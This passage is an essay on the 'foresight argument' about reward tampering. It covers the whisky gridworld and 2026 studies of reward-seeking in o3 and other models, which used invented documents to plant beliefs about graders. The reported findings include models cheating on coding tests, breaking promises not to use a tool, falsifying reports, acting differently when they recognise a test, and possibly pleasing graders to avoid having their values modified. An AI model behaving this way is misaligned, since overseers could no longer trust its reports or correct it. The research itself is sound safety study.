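Suppose the gold is eight steps beyond the flask, and an agent that has drunk the whisky takes 60 steps on average to get there. If we ignore the discount factor, Q-learning estimates the value of drinking as 5 + 50 − 8 = 47, compared with 42 for walking on. Sarsa includes the effect of the random moves, so its estimate for drinking is 5 + 50 − 60 = −5.

The results matched this reasoning. Agents that used Q-learning drank the whisky and earned less reward, while agents that used Sarsa learned to avoid it. Leike and colleagues also found that Rainbow agents quickly learned to avoid the whisky when each update used the rewards from three steps instead of one. They didn't report results for A2C because the whisky works by changing a setting that A2C doesn't have.

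The Q-learning agents made much the same mistake as the "ignorant" agent in Everitt and colleagues' proofs. The Sarsa agents, like the "realistic" agent in those proofs, accounted for how they would actually behave after drinking. This supports one part of the foresight argument, that an agent's assumptions about its future behaviour can determine whether it accepts a harmful change.

But the Sarsa agents learned the effect of drinking only by drinking during training, and they started each new attempt sober. An agent that tampered with its reward might still be affected on its next attempt, because the tampering could change its weights.

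The whisky also makes the agent clumsy without changing its values, which is more like drunkenness than addiction. Because drinking lowers the total reward, an agent that cared only about reward should refuse too. Grietzer's potion experiment, where drinking would increase the reward, would be a better test of whether an agent protects other values.

Language models have read about alcohol, so they might foresee the danger before their first drink. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) tests them on text versions of Leike and colleagues' games, including this one. According to Metoyer's summary, the models exploited flaws in the games' rewards, and reinforcement learning made them settle on locally rewarding strategies before they had discovered safer ones. Çağatan and Zhao tried rewarding more varied behaviour during training, but a small incentive had no effect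 and a large one made training unstable.

The foresight argument faces this problem when an agent tampers early in training, but the findings don't show whether the models could have predicted how training would change them. In at least one of the games, the exploit also earned more of the reward that training was optimising, so ordinary reinforcement is enough to explain its use.

*Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) also uses the whisky game, but it describes the flask to the agent only as an "item" worth 5. The instructions don't mention the random moves, so the agent has to discover the danger by experience. To test foresight, experimenters would need to explain the effect before the first drink. They could then compare a flask that makes the agent clumsy with one that would lead training to change its values.

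### Do language models learn to please their graders?

Foresight gives an agent less protection if training increases w, its interest in reward.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) looked for such an increase in OpenAI's o3 model. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader, the process that scores its outputs, and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. A model that just repeats whatever training has reinforced doesn't count, so the study bears directly on Turner's argument that reward can shape an agent without the agent coming to care about it.

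Reward-seeking is hard to detect when the grader rewards what the developers want, because a model that follows either of them behaves the same way. Højmark and colleagues avoided this problem by giving models false beliefs. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy read, for example, that the grader preferred single quotation marks in computer code while OpenAI's leadership preferred double ones. The other read the reverse. It was evidence of reward-seeking if both copies tended to use the marks they believed the grader preferred. The documents described only what each party wanted, not how models behaved, so the copies couldn't be imitating behaviour they had read about.

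The researchers used this method to test four versions of o3 on 14 sets of coding tasks. The versions were saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. On average, later versions sided more strongly with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and invented European laws, though the increase was clear on some sets of tasks and uncertain on others. Later versions differed little from earlier ones when the conflict was between two parties other than the grader.

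They also tested honesty. A supervisor asked the model to promise not to use a tool that it needed to finish its coding task. The documents said either that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, or the reverse. The table shows how often the models broke their promise.

| Version of o3 | Believed the grader rewarded finishing the task | Believed the grader rewarded honesty |
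|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

Believing that the grader rewarded finishing the task roughly doubled the odds of a broken promise in the early version and multiplied them by nearly 70 in the late version. Højmark and colleagues found a similar pattern in a test where the model could falsify a report. The late version already broke its promise at close to the 87 per cent rate before it read any of the documents, so the largest change was that it became honest when it believed honesty would be rewarded.

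This is good evidence that the late version responded to what it believed about its grader. But it doesn't make the model a reward optimizer by Turner's definition, because breaking its promise both completed the task and pleased the grader.

Some of the researchers' other tests come closer to Turner's definition. In one example, a user asked for an odd number, but other text in the prompt showed that the grader rewarded even numbers, and the model gave one. In tests of this more direct reward-seeking, two versions of o3 acted to please the grader in 39 to 42 per cent of cases. These figures are harder to interpret because models sometimes recognised that they were being tested and chose the answer they thought the testers wanted.

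Højmark and colleagues also studied models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained on coding tasks until they learned to cheat on the tests. On one set of short tasks, beliefs about the grader shifted the coding style of the original gpt-oss-120b model by an average of 33 percentage points, compared with 86 points after it had learned to cheat. For another model, Kimi K2.5, the shift rose from 2 to 15 points. The documents never mentioned the forms of cheating that the models had learned, so the models seem to have acquired a broader tendency to please the grader.

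This supports the foresight argument's premise that training would change the values of an agent that tampers, or at least its behaviour in situations unlike those where it tampered. It is also a little like addiction, in that a rewarded shortcut can make a learner more responsive to reward in general. But the argument works only if the agent also predicts this change and refuses to cheat because of it. Redwood's models learned to cheat, and the tests don't show whether they had anticipated what cheating would do to them.

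Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that its Claude Fable 5 model internally distinguished tasks that were easier to exploit from those that were harder to exploit. This distinction grew during training, as did reasoning about graders that the model didn't put into words. When researchers altered the model's internal representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and it earned less reward in training. This model seems to have represented its grader and used that representation, although the policy-gradient formula doesn't require a network to represent reward. Developers and outside evaluators have also reported models that targeted their graders in real training runs and evaluations.

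The o3 results come from one training run and mostly from short coding tasks. Reading thousands of invented documents might have changed the models in ways besides giving them new beliefs. To check their method, the researchers trained models to please a known party and tested whether the method would identify that party. The method usually did, but models trained to please users still sided slightly with the grader on three of four sets of tasks. This could be a fault in the method, though the researchers think the training hadn't fully overcome an existing tendency to favour the grader.

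Even if the measurements are right, they don't show why a model follows its grader. Højmark and colleagues distinguish a model that wants approval for its own sake from one that seeks approval to protect some other goal, for example by avoiding modification. They can't tell from their tests which kind a model is. The difference matters for the foresight argument, because a model that foresaw how training could change its values might please the grader to keep them, and so behave the same way as a model that wants reward.

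Experimenters might separate the two motives by convincing a model that its training had ended and that no one would use its scores. If the model still tried to please the grader, that would suggest it wanted approval for its own sake, because a model that had been protecting its values would have no further reason to.
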